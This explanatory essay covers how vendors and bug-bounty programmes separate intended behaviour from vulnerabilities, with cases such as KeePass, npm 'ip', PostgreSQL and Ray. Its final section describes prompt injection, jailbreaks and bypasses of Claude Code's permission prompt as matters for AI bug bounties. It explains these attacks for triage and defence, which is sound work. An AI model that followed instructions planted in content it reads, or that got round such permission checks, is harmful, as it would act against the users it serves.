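Chrome's developers exclude from their threat model attackers who have logged in to a device as its user or can run software with that user's privileges. Such an attacker can replace Chrome's program files, change its settings, read the user's data and email it elsewhere. The developers argue that no application could offer a serious guarantee against this. They apply the same reasoning to infected computers, where the attacker may be far away but has the same powers. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, a series by Microsoft's Edge team, begins with the same exclusion.

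The exclusion covers only what the user's account could already do. If someone with an ordinary account can use Chrome's updater to gain higher privileges on the computer, the developers may treat that as a vulnerability, because the operating system had not given the account those privileges. The product also matters. If an employee gets around an employer's Chrome policy, that is generally not a security bug on Windows, but it may be one on ChromeOS, where the browser is more closely tied to the operating system and can offer stronger guarantees.

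### The KeePass dispute

KeePass is a password manager that stores passwords in an encrypted database, which the user opens with a master key. Its triggers perform an action automatically when a chosen event occurs. According to a CVE record published on 22 January 2023 (GCVE, 2023), someone who can write to KeePass's configuration file can add a trigger that exports the passwords in readable form. NVD's *CVE-2023-24055 Detail* marks the record as disputed and gives the vendor's position that the database is not meant to be secure against someone with that much access to the computer.

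Nobody disputed that the export worked. KeePass had argued since April 2019 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Top password manager denies its entire database can be stolen*. In *Security Issues*, KeePass argues that changing the configuration file adds nothing, because an attacker who can do so could already reach the passwords by other means. In a normal installation, the file is inside the user's profile directory, and someone who can write to it can typically write to the rest of the profile, so they could install malware that runs the next time the user logs in. In the portable version, the file is beside the program itself, which the attacker could replace.

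In the forum thread *Improve the security of password exports*, a user argued the opposite. The attack needed only "a simple text editor (not a spyware)", the user wrote, and most people would not expect a password manager to export everything without asking. The user also asked why anyone would need KeePass if only a secure computer could prevent the attack. The developer, Dominik Reichl, replied that KeePass already had a setting, which could be enforced, to request the master key before an export. In another discussion, listed in *Activity for joint_striker*, joint_striker pointed out that security software would eventually recognise a malicious plug-in, whereas the export required only a change to some text.

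Ducklin, in *Password-stealing “vulnerability” reported in KeePass*, saw merit on both sides. The attack did not require administrator rights, and KeePass has protections against some more powerful attackers. But Ducklin argued that if misusing files an account can already change were a vulnerability, the Windows command for deleting files would be one too. KeePass describes its extra protections as useful only against some general-purpose spyware, so they aren't a promise to resist an attacker who controls the account.

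For a normal installation, KeePass has the better argument under rule 4.1.2, because the attacker could already get the passwords. The objectors are right that the comparison ignores effort and the risk of detection, so planting malware counts the same as editing a line of text if both end with the same stolen passwords. KeePass's argument also covers only what write access "typically" allows. If someone kept the configuration file in a shared folder, for example, another person might be able to change that file and nothing else, and the export would then give that person passwords they couldn't already get.

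Some warnings left the attacker's starting position out of the classification. *Warning* (2023), from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre (CCB), listed the type as "Unauthenticated RCE" (remote code execution without logging in), although the same page listed write access to a file as a condition. An agent that read only the type would get the attacker's starting position wrong.

KeePass changed the behaviour anyway. Version 2.53.1 removed the option to export without re-entering the master key (KeePass, 2023). On 9 February, Willy (2023), in *2.53.1*, complained of having to enter the master password twice because a trigger made a backup whenever the database opened. Version 2.54, released that June, moved triggers to a separate "enforced" configuration file and disabled any stored elsewhere. According to KeePass' *Configuration*, this file is in the program's directory, which ordinary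 users cannot change if an administrator installed the program. Someone who could write only to the user's profile could therefore no longer add a working trigger, but could still plant malware there. KeePass still maintains that the original behaviour was "not really a security vulnerability", so the fix is weak evidence that its developer came to see it as one.

KeePass's response to another flaw that year helps to distinguish intended behaviour from a flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-32784 Detail*, someone with a copy of the computer's memory could recover the master password, except for its first character, even after the user had locked or closed KeePass. The copy could come from a file that Windows writes when the computer hibernates. HotHardware's *Simple Security Exploit Allows Retrieval Of KeePass Master Password, Patch Inbound* reports that Reichl confirmed the flaw, and version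 2.54 included a fix. This attacker also needs access to the user's files or memory. But reading an old hibernation file does not let them plant malware and wait for the user to type the password, so the flaw lets them recover a password they could not otherwise get.

### Flaws that work together

Testing each report alone can miss what several flaws allow together. Suppose one flaw reveals where a program keeps its code in memory, and another lets an attacker redirect the program to an address of their choice. The first flaw harms nobody by itself, and the second alone may only let the attacker crash the program. With both, the attacker may be able to run their own code. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of abilities each flaw gives, the set for both flaws together can contain forbidden abilities that are in neither. A triager could close both reports correctly under the formula and still leave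 users exposed.

Browser developers deal with this by defending several boundaries in sequence. Chrome processes web pages in a renderer, a program confined to a sandbox. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker may already have taken over the renderer and can run any code inside its sandbox. The attacker would then need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. An agent that had learned to reject any attack that requires the attacker to be running code already would wrongly dismiss reports of this second flaw. To judge them correctly, the agent would need to know whether the attacker's code is running in the sandbox, where Chrome still tries to contain it, or with the full privileges of the user's account.

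Surrounding defences can also change what a flaw adds. Chrome's MiraclePtr protects against some faults in which a program uses memory it has already released. Chromium's developers treat the faults it covers as functional bugs, because it is designed to prevent exploitation every time. But other companies build products from Chromium's code with different settings, so a functional bug in Chrome may be a security flaw in their products.

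### Privileges that cost nothing

The comparison can also start from the wrong level of access. Suppose a report shows that members of an online project can download its customer files. A triager might close it because members are supposed to have those files. If any visitor can make themselves a member, though, the triager should start from what a visitor is allowed to do, which doesn't include downloading the files. The flaw may be in how people join rather than in the download page, but closing the report would leave the files open to everyone.

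CERT/CC's *Privileges Required* describes part of the scoring system for vulnerability severity. Under it, an account that people can create for themselves does not generally count as a required privilege if attackers can grant themselves the privileges as part of the attack. But the same description excludes from the measure how attackers got their credentials beforehand, "e.g., free trial accounts". A triager who reads only a severity score may therefore not learn how easily an outsider could meet the conditions for the attack.

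Tricking a user can also be an easy way to meet a condition. Chrome's developers trust whatever a user enters into an AI feature, even if the user copied it from a malicious site, because people often copy and paste text. They do treat it as a security bug if a page misleads a "reasonable and prudent" user about which site they are on, but not if it only gets the user to download an unexpected file, since the user still has to decide whether to run it. These are judgements about what users can fairly be expected to notice, and another vendor could reasonably make different ones.

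### Products that defend against powerful attackers

Some products are designed to protect data even from people who control the rest of the machine. For example, Windows programs can keep encryption keys in a protected area of memory called a VBS enclave, and Microsoft's *Everything Old Is New Again* describes enclaves as protecting data "from even malicious administrators". An administrator can normally read any program's memory, so a triager might close a report that an administrator had read a program's keys. But if the keys were in an enclave, the administrator has gained access that the enclave was designed to prevent.

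The maxim that an attacker is already inside the hatchway would give the wrong answer here, because the enclave is a second security boundary that the attacker has not yet crossed. Before closing a report because the attacker is already powerful, a triager therefore has to check the product's documentation, or a vendor's general policy such as Microsoft's servicing criteria, for promises about defending against that attacker.

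## Documented behaviour, default settings and responsibility for safe use

If a product's manual describes the behaviour in a vulnerability report, the vendor can also argue that the behaviour was disclosed and that anyone it harmed should have configured the product differently. This argument matters most for default settings, which apply until someone changes them.

### The rule on default settings

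Under rule 4.1.3, the CVE Program recommends that CNAs treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but warns that these decisions can be complicated and may lead to more disputes than others. When discussing an earlier wording, participants objected that people disagree about what "insecure" means, and they kept returning to surprise as a better test. The current rule has six sub-rules. Under the mandatory one, CNAs must make reasonable efforts to understand the default settings, and should consider the documentation, general knowledge and common uses. A reviewer can then treat the other five as questions, although the CVE Program does not prescribe an order.

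| Question | If so, the CNA | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Did an authorised user change the setting, in a way that is well documented or commonly understood? | does not treat it as a vulnerability | should |
| Does the default have security effects that are surprising or poorly documented? | treats it as a vulnerability | should |
| Does the default allow direct exploitation? | treats it as a vulnerability | should |
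| Is the default both consistently well documented and widely known? | can decide that it is not a vulnerability | may |
| Has the supplier called the default a vulnerability, or changed it to address one? | agrees with the supplier | should |

The sub-rules can conflict. Suppose a server accepts commands without a password until someone sets one, and the first page of its manual explains this. The default allows direct exploitation, so a CNA should recognise a vulnerability. But if the default is also widely known, the CNA may decide that there is none. "Should" is a recommendation and "may" leaves the choice open, but the rule does not specify which sub-rule takes priority, so two careful CNAs could reach opposite results. The CNA may rule out a vulnerability on this basis only if the default is both documented and widely known. A warning deep inside a long manual meets only the first condition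 at best.

The standard description of this weakness covers insecure defaults that somebody is meant to change, so it still applies if a vendor says administrators were supposed to change the setting. CIRCL's *CWE-1188* lists an example from Liferay Portal, a platform for building websites. By default, older versions did not ask new users to verify their email addresses, so attackers could open accounts with addresses they didn't control.

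Adding a safer option may not be enough either. In September 2025, Misskey, an open-source social network, added a setting that could stop attackers from evading its limit on login attempts. But the default was insecure, so a server could remain vulnerable until its administrator changed the setting. According to CIRCL, the developers fixed this in a later version by reversing the default. Once a supplier has changed a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the old default was a vulnerability.

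Apache APISIX's maintainers count both widening the list of addresses that can reach the administration interface and leaving the default access key in place as operator misconfiguration. The rule also separates these, because only widening the list is a change by an authorised user. The 2020 attack required both, so a CNA could argue for either result.

### The library or the application that calls it

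Software libraries raise a similar question. The programmer who calls a function decides what data to give it and how to use the result, so a flaw may be harmless in one application and cause serious harm in another.

The npm package "ip" provides functions for working with internet addresses in Node.js programs. It had more than 16 million downloads a week in mid-2024, according to *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating* (Gooding, 2024). Its `isPublic()` function checks whether an address belongs to the public internet or to a private network, but it gave the wrong answer for some private addresses written in unusual ways.

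A website that fetches pages for its visitors might use `isPublic()` to refuse private addresses. A wrong answer could let a visitor make the server contact machines inside the company's network, an attack called server-side request forgery. The first public description of CVE-2023-42282 claimed a much more serious flaw, saying that an attacker could "execute arbitrary code" through the function. Mühlenhoff (2024) passed that description on to Debian's maintainers in *Bug#1063535*.

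The package's maintainer, Fedor Indutny, called the security impact "rather dubious". According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), he argued that the addresses would usually come from the operating system and that programs were unlikely to pass user input to the function. In a comment that treadful quotes on a discussion forum, he said he hadn't really intended the package for security checks. He was curious how untrusted input could determine where a connection came from.

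Indutny also objected that nobody had involved him before users started getting warnings. But the reporter's timeline, which dawidurbanski copied into *Socks package depends on vulnerable package ip*, lists a first contact through the bounty platform huntr in December 2022 and two reminders in early 2023, with no response before publication in February 2024. Both accounts could be true if the messages never reached him. Either way, the CVE record appeared without the maintainer's view of what the function was for.

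Downstream users replied with ways the bug could do harm, and JFrog reports that some gave real examples of software that would be vulnerable. treadful thought it odd to deny that the package had a security role, because its entire purpose seemed to be checking input.

Indutny had a good case against the critical rating, but a weaker one for removing the advisory. The function was meant to classify addresses, so its wrong answers were a bug however people used it. The bug violates a security policy only where an application relies on the answer to keep attackers out. GitHub's advisory, as reproduced by CIRCL, includes this condition by requiring that the function protect sensitive code and receive user input.

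GitHub lowered the flaw's rating from critical to low, and Indutny reopened the project's repository, which he had made read-only in protest. Debian's *CVE-2023-42282* calls the flaw a "minor issue". But OSV, another widely used database, still listed a score of 9.8 out of 10 in October 2026 (*CVE-2023-42282*, 2024). An agent that ranked findings by score would treat this flaw as urgent or trivial depending on which database it consulted.

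The first fix missed some unusual notations. ouuan (2024) reported the remaining ones in *NPM ip package still incorrectly identifies some private IP addresses as public*, and GitHub rated the new advisory as high severity. ouuan disagreed, estimating that the flaw had little or no severity in most applications, moderate severity in some and high only rarely. ouuan also warned that even a correct `isPublic()` would probably not be enough to prevent request forgery. A third record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59437*, concerns one more misclassified address. Its effect depends on the operating system and the version of the application, and its severity score is only 3.2.

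The CVE rules suggest how to divide responsibility when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, one identifier covers them all. When a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is uncertain, the CVE Program recommends separate identifiers.

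By this test, responsibility lies partly with the applications that use "ip". A program can safely use `isPublic()` to label addresses in a log, but not as its only barrier against visitors' requests. But the library also had a defect, which its maintainer was best placed to correct. More than 3,500 projects depended on the package, and one correction in the library would spare each of them from writing a workaround. The library can therefore be responsible for giving a correct answer while the application is responsible for not relying on that answer alone.

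A project can make part of this division explicit. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in Erlang and related languages, treats direct calls to functions marked as internal as outside a product's supported security boundary. A library could similarly warn that a function is unsuitable for security checks. The warning would give fair notice to programmers who read it, but would not protect an application that already relied on the function.

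Many warnings about "ip" reached people whose applications never called `isPublic()`. One user in the thread that ouuan started had the package only as a dependency of another package, and found none of its code in the finished application. Another participant replied that, if so, the application wasn't vulnerable. An agent can check an application by finding the calls to `isPublic()`, tracing where the addresses come from and seeing what the program does with the result. This can settle whether that application is at risk, but not what severity rating the library's vulnerability record should give.

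### PostgreSQL and a documented privilege

The PostgreSQL database system has a command, `COPY ... PROGRAM`, that runs other programs on the database server. In 2019 a CVE record presented this as a vulnerability. According to the record, quoted in Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9193*, superusers, who have full control of the database, and members of one special group can run operating-system commands. The description was accurate, so this was a by-design finding.

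PostgreSQL's security team answered in *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) that there is deliberately no security boundary between a database superuser and the operating-system account that runs the server. For the same reason, PostgreSQL will not run under the computer's administrator account. In the developers' discussion *CVE-2019-9193 about COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM*, Verite (2019) pointed out that superusers could already run code by installing an extension or creating a function. In the notation used earlier, COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM added nothing to A \ B for them.

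The manual explained the command better than the principle behind it. It stated who could use the command and that the command could run any program available to the server. But in the discussion that Verite started, Tom Lane, one of the developers, could not remember a passage about the missing boundary and doubted that the project had set out its security model anywhere. Another developer recalled that the manual once had a chapter on security, which the project later removed. A reader of the command's page could learn that the behaviour was intended, but would have had to work out the wider policy from scattered warnings.

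Poor documentation probably wasn't the main cause of the dispute. According to Lane, somebody at Trustwave, the security company that published the claim, had already asked PostgreSQL's security team about the behaviour and agreed that it didn't violate the security model. Magnus Hagander, another developer, wrote that the claim's original author had since more or less accepted that it was not a vulnerability, but still disagreed with the design.

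Red Hat closed its own copy of the report because the functionality was expected and documented. The PostgreSQL project has since stated a general rule in its *Security Information*: a superuser's actions are not vulnerabilities, but a way for an unprivileged user to become a superuser generally is one.

Attackers did use the command. EDB, which sells PostgreSQL products, discusses press reports that the command had helped PGMiner, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency. This doesn't make the command a vulnerability, because an attacker must already have superuser rights or belong to the special group to use it. The flaw to look for is whatever gave the attacker that access. Exploitation is good evidence that a behaviour can do harm, but it doesn't show which part of the system failed.

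### Ray and a documented condition

Ray is an open-source framework from the company Anyscale for spreading AI workloads across many computers. By default, its job interface runs submitted programs on those computers without requiring a login. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), this lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code. The record is tagged as disputed and gives Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because the documentation restricts Ray to "a strictly controlled network environment". According to TechTarget, Anyscale fixed four other reported flaws in version 2.8.1 but called the missing login a feature.

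Researchers at Oligo Security later found attackers using the interface in a campaign the researchers named ShadowRay. Attackers had already compromised thousands of Ray servers exposed to the internet, they reported. They argued that some operators may have missed the relevant part of the documentation and that others didn't know about the feature. Because the record was tagged as disputed, most static scanning tools did not alert development teams to it. Positive Technologies describes a later campaign that built a self-spreading botnet, and puts the number of Ray servers that attackers could reach at more than 230,000, whether or not they had been taken over.

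PostgreSQL's command and Ray's interface both run programs by design. Their owners had documented both, and botnets used both. The important difference is who enforces the documented condition. PostgreSQL refuses the command unless the user has the necessary rights. Ray, by default, relies on the surrounding network to keep strangers out. If an operator misconfigures the network, Ray has no check of its own to stop a stranger from running code.

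Anyscale's reasoning is consistent if everyone who can reach Ray is trusted, since those people are allowed to run programs anyway. But when a cluster is exposed to the internet, a stranger with no rights on it can run code there. The company can fairly reply that the operator exposed it. The dispute is about whether a product should still protect people who don't meet its conditions for safe use, especially when the consequences are so serious.

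Under the current wording of rule 4.1.3, the researchers have the better case. The missing login was a default and allowed direct exploitation, so a CNA should recognise a vulnerability. The exception for documented defaults also requires the default to be widely known, and the thousands of compromised servers suggest that many operators did not know about it or did not understand the risk.

### What happened to Ray next

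Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, introduced token authentication, which requires a secret value with each request, but left it off by default. VulnCheck, a security company authorised to assign CVE identifiers, assigned a new one, CVE-2025-34351, to this default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives it a severity score of 9.3 and notes that Anyscale planned to turn authentication on by default in a future release.

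According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck withdrew the record after six days, on 2 December, at the request of MITRE, which was acting as a top-level Root. The stated reason was that the record did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A later edit added that it conflicted with the 2023 record.

The conflict alone might have justified the withdrawal, since two records for one problem cause confusion. The first reason is more significant because, under it, the vendor's security model was decisive even after the attacks. The decision predates the current CNA rules, so it is not a direct ruling on their wording. Oddly, the 2023 record remained public, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked it as disputed in October 2026, while the record about the same missing login in a newer version had been withdrawn.

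In May 2026, the entry in GitLab's vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), still listed the withdrawn record as critical and gave no solution, although its description included Anyscale's advice to turn on authentication. A scanner that used this database could report a vulnerability that the CVE Program no longer recognised, though the warning would still be useful to an operator whose cluster was exposed.

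Another flaw in the same interface did become an accepted vulnerability. Ray's check to block requests from web browsers did not work reliably with Firefox and Safari, so a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to reach a copy of Ray on the developer's computer. Ray 2.52.0 replaced the check with stronger controls. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), the person who reported the flaw blamed the long-standing decision not to require authentication. Resecurity reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026.

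Both attacks let an outsider run code through an interface without a login. They are classified differently partly because Ray had tried and failed to block browser requests, but had never tried to identify other callers. This gives vendors an awkward incentive, because a weak defence can lead to a CVE record when having no defence would not.

The browser flaw also weakens the argument from a controlled network, because a developer's browser regularly loads pages from strangers even on a laptop behind a company firewall. Another record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), covers some requests that the newer browser controls missed. A page could use these requests to delete jobs or shut down a service in versions up to 2.53.0, where those functions did not require authentication by default.

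In August 2026, Anyscale still described token authentication as opt-in but recommended turning it on, calling it "a direct and effective control against this attack class". Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default, but Ray's development documentation explains how to opt out of authentication, which suggests that a later version will enable it by default. If Anyscale makes that change to address a vulnerability, the sub-rule says other CNAs should agree that the old default was a vulnerability. The sub-rule would not apply if Anyscale presented the change as ordinary hardening.

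Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform includes a controlled network environment for Ray, with network isolation and authentication. Red Hat thus does work for its users that Ray's documentation leaves to providers and developers. As a result, two companies could run the same release of Ray with the same documentation, and only one of them might be exposed.

### What documentation proves

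A passage in the manual is good evidence that the owner knew about a behaviour, and usually that the owner chose to keep it. A warning added after someone reported the behaviour doesn't establish what the owner intended, or told users, before the report. Even an early and clear warning is weak evidence that users are safe, because they may not have read it or may wrongly believe they have met its conditions. Ray's documentation stated its main condition plainly, while PostgreSQL's developers struggled to find theirs in writing, yet PostgreSQL was better protected because it checked each user's rights.

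An agent should therefore use the same passage differently depending on its task. If it is triaging a report against Ray itself, the sentence about controlled networks explains why Anyscale is likely to reject the report. If it is reviewing one company's Ray cluster, the sentence is a requirement the company has to meet, and the agent must check who can reach the job interface. If strangers can, the company has a serious vulnerability in its deployment, even though Anyscale regards the missing login as intended.

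## Bug-bounty scope rules and the labels put on rejected reports

A company that runs a bug bounty decides which findings are vulnerabilities and which are worth its time and money. It can reject a report of a serious flaw because the flaw is in someone else's product or because the company already knows about it. Bounty platforms publish many of these decisions, which could serve as examples of what vendors regard as intended behaviour, but the published label often covers several different reasons for rejection.

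### Two kinds of scope

A bug-bounty programme's scope lists the assets (websites, apps, devices and code) that researchers may test, and the kinds of finding, such as denial of service or missing security headers, that the programme will or won't accept. A report can be out of scope because of the asset tested or the kind of finding.

For *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (2018), Laszka, Zhao and colleagues collected the rules of 111 public programmes on HackerOne in January 2016 and sorted the statements into 12 categories. Organisations often excluded an asset because somebody else controlled it. Shopify, for example, excluded three of its web addresses because third parties operated the sites. Factlink asked researchers to test only its staging site, a test copy of the service that was "otherwise identical to production", so a flaw found there would probably also exist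 on the excluded production site.

Organisations excluded some types of finding from their bug bounties mostly because they saw little or no risk in them. A common example was a malicious link that logs a user out. Some organisations excluded denial of service because they already knew they were vulnerable to it, so excluding it came close to admitting a flaw.

Zheng and colleagues describe a report that a website, airship.paragonie.com, revealed the full path of a file on its server. They regard the issue as real, but the reviewer closed the report because the site was out of scope. The same disclosure on an in-scope site might have been accepted, or rejected for another reason.

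At least one platform lets companies accept valid reports that are out of scope. According to Intigriti's *Out of scope findings*, the platform's reviewers usually reject such reports, and the reporter gets no money or reputation points. But if the business impact is clear, the reviewers may pass the report to the company, which can accept it. The reporter then gets no bounty but gains reputation based on the severity, and the company can add a bonus.

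### Reasons for an exclusion

GitHub, which hosts software projects, publishes an unusually detailed list of findings it won't reward. The list, *Ineligible submissions*, introduces them as features that work as intended or low risks that the company accepts, but the individual entries give a wider range of reasons.

| Reason | Finding that GitHub excludes | When it could still qualify |
|---|---|---|
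| Intended | Users have root access to the temporary machines that run their automated jobs | The access reaches other users' machines |
| Accepted risk | People can find out whether an email address or username is in use | No exception given |
| Already known | A GitHub service runs software with a publicly known vulnerability | 30 days have passed since disclosure and the reporter demonstrates actual impact |
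| Someone else's product | The flaw is in an upstream dependency | It substantially affects GitHub's production systems and customer data |
| Hard to prevent | Response times reveal whether a private repository exists | No exception given |

Only the first row is good evidence of intended behaviour. In the last row, GitHub explains that its architecture prevents it from stopping these timing attacks systematically, not that strangers should be able to learn which private repositories exist. Similarly, GitHub sends reports about the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which owns the extension and may well treat them as vulnerabilities.

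Root access is part of the service only on the user's own machine, as with rented virtual machines. An agent that remembered only "root access in GitHub Actions is ineligible" would therefore dismiss some of the reports GitHub most wants.

GitHub makes users confirm their identity again before certain high-risk actions, a check it calls "sudo mode". Under one entry, if an action lacks the check, the company has "likely accepted its risk", so reporters have to infer a decision from the check's absence. The absence could still be an oversight, and GitHub calls most but not all such reports ineligible.

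### What the closing labels mean

When a programme on HackerOne closes a report, it assigns a closing state, which changes the reporter's reputation score. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the main states as follows.

| State | Meaning | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vulnerability no longer exists and needs no further action | +7 |
| Informative | The report contains valid information that requires no action | 0 |
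| Not Applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and does not demonstrate security implications | −5 |
| Spam | The report does not describe a legitimate vulnerability, and may be incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

A fifth state, Duplicate, can raise, lower or not affect the score, depending on what happened to the original report and whether it was already public. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, everyone starts with 100 points, and a score that falls too far limits how many reports a person can submit. The penalties both record an outcome and discourage careless reporting.

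There is no separate report state for intended behaviour. Programmes often mark a report Informative if it is out of scope, or if it describes a known issue listed on their security page or a risk they have accepted. A report also becomes Informative automatically after waiting more than 30 days for information the programme requested. In that case, the reporter may simply have stopped replying, and nobody may have decided whether the behaviour was a flaw.

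Programmes also use the states differently. In May 2026, GitHub announced that it would close reports in its known ineligible categories as Not Applicable. One such category is reports about ways to find out which usernames exist. GitHub acknowledges that several ways exist and calls this an accepted risk. The behaviour is real and reproducible, so it fits HackerOne's description of Informative better, but closing these reports as Not Applicable penalises people who submit without reading GitHub's list. Another programme could close an identical report as Informative, even though the behaviour is the same.

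Other organisations define their labels more narrowly. Salesforce's *Achieve success with your vulnerability report* reserves Informative for submissions with no security impact. *Reports basics*, from the bounty platform HackenProof, lists a separate "Out of scope" label for useful reports outside the programme's focus. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* requires engineers to determine whether a report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate. Teaching agents to recognise intended behaviour requires GitLab's internal distinction between a feature and an informative report, but HackerOne's closing states don't preserve it.

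Google's "Won't fix" status is just as broad. Google's *Frequently asked questions* gives three possible reasons:

- The product is working as intended.
- The security impact is too small, and Google has accepted the risk.
- Google found the issue internally before the report arrived and is already working on it.

When the third reason applies, Google is fixing the problem even though the status is "Won't fix". Reporters receive an explanation and can challenge it, but someone who sees only the status cannot tell which reason applied.

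Chromium's *Life of a ChromeOS Bug* describes a more precise set of labels for ordinary bugs. ChromeOS developers divide "Won't Fix" into problems they could not reproduce, intended behaviour, issues that later changes made obsolete, and changes that are not feasible. Only the intended-behaviour category establishes that the developers wanted the behaviour, but it also includes feature requests that the team has decided not to build.

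Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, renamed its "Won't fix" outcome because the words suggested that a customer was knowingly leaving something broken. Bugcrowd's *The informational revolution* gives the example of a report about links in its researchers' profiles, which spammers might use to promote websites in search results. Bugcrowd had already instructed search engines to ignore the links, and it displayed a profile only after the researcher had made a valid submission. The company could describe leaving the links unchanged as accepting a small risk, or argue that the feature worked and there was nothing to fix.

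The difference mattered to some customers for legal or compliance reasons. The new label, "Informational", avoids the awkward implication but still combines both cases. Bugcrowd also admitted that some of its statistics counted "won't fix" reports as valid and others did not, so anyone comparing rates of valid reports would need to know which method each figure used.

A programme can also refuse to pay for a report and still consider fixing the issue. Slashdot quotes an article from The Register about a researcher named O'Leary, who submitted a report to Google's cloud programme. On 7 April, Google told O'Leary that the report would not receive a reward and that the software was "working as intended", but added that the product team might still fix the issue. Nearly three months later, the case still had a high priority and the status "in progress (accepted)". An agent could classify the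 behaviour as intended or as a flaw, depending on which field of the record it read.

### Studies of rejected reports

In 2021, Saman Shafigh and three colleagues published a study of why programmes reject reports. They examined invalid reports that HackerOne had disclosed in full (1,028 of them, according to Zheng and colleagues). The most common reason for rejection was that the report was out of scope, followed by false positives. Reviewers had based the out-of-scope decisions on each programme's policy page, so Shafigh and colleagues then studied policy pages on two major platforms. They found that the type of vulnerability was the main characteristic that put a report out of scope, and identified the nine types that programmes were least interested in.

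The result fits the distinction between a flaw and a finding that a programme will pay for. If scope is the most common reason for rejection, a large collection of rejected reports will contain many accurate ones. Accurate reports may even outnumber false ones, though the ranking of rejection reasons alone doesn't establish that.

Shafigh and colleagues suggested that programmes could use the nine types as a blacklist to identify reports that are probably out of scope. This could save reviewers time, but a filter based only on type would miss exceptions, because a rejected report and one that earns a bounty could have the same type. GitHub, for instance, lets users include some HTML in their text and rejects reports that merely point this out, but it may pay for a report that uses the same HTML to do something malicious.

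The taxonomy by Zheng and colleagues is more helpful for separating reasons. They developed it for information disclosure, the most frequent type in their collection, with 931 of 9,942 HackerOne reports. It divides Informative reports into 12 groups and adds one group each for Not Applicable, Duplicate and Spam. Several of the Informative groups would lead to quite different conclusions about the reported behaviour:

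- "System function" covers intended behaviour and design trade-offs between usability and security.
- "Risk assessment" covers valid findings whose impact is too low for the programme to act.
- "Third-party related issues" come from dependencies or services that the programme does not control.
- "Tool/protocol behavior" covers what the underlying tools, frameworks or infrastructure normally do.
- "Scope/policy issues" fall outside the programme's scope or break its disclosure rules.

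A finding in the second or third group can be a real vulnerability. Findings in the first and fourth groups are usually by design, although in the fourth the tool's owner made the decision. HackerOne labels them all Informative.

Some of the groups still mix cases that an agent would need to separate. "Technical issues" includes known bugs, false positives and problems nobody could reproduce, so it combines true reports with false ones. "System function" combines behaviour the owner wants with behaviour the owner merely tolerates. The taxonomy covers only one type of vulnerability. The published version has no count for each group, so it can't be used to estimate how often programmes reject a report because the behaviour was intended. Zheng and colleagues later used the taxonomy to help language models recognise invalid reports, and they counted Informative reports as invalid.

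Clearer rules might prevent some rejections, and Laszka and colleagues looked for evidence of this. The rules they measured ranged from 72 to 1,744 words, with an average of 481, and on average required some college education to read. Programmes with longer rules had resolved more bugs, with about 18 more per extra 100 words in the simplest statistical model and about 9 more after the researchers controlled for the average bounty, the programme's age and the website's popularity.

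The relationship almost disappeared in the fullest model, which also controlled for particular clauses and for statements about topics such as test accounts and source code. Other things being equal, programmes with a clause on public disclosure had resolved about 60 more bugs, and those with a clause on duplicate reports about 47 more, though the second result was statistically weaker. These estimates are rough because the model included only 54 programmes. The researchers also acknowledge that organisations with longer rules may put more effort into working with reporters or have more systems in scope. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a longer exclusion list would by itself bring better reports.

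### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

AI companies have had to decide how their bug bounties should treat two ways of manipulating a language model. In a jailbreak, a user finds a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them while doing a task for someone else.

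Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 limits its main bounty to infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and people who find them should write to a separate email address. Jailbreaks are excluded because other teams and channels handle them. Anthropic has paid for them through invite-only programmes, such as the one in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), and in 2026 it published a draft framework for rating their severity.

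Anthropic's policy does not mention prompt injection by name, but two of its notes on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, help distinguish vulnerabilities from intended behaviour. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass this request, but warns that it will probably close many as duplicates because it is already working on a general fix. Users can also turn on a mode in which the agent edits files without asking. If other software on the computer then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. In both cases, code the user never looked at may run, but only in the first did Claude Code fail to ask for permission when it was supposed to.

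In March 2026, OpenAI started a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts prompt injections in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

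The 50 per cent threshold helps reviewers because an attack that rarely works is hard to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an injection works one time in five and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A report that falls below the threshold may still describe an attack that OpenAI would want to prevent.

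In a table of its rules, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. Google replaced these rules with a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directed concerns about a model's content to the feedback button inside each product, which records details that Google's safety teams need, such as the model version.

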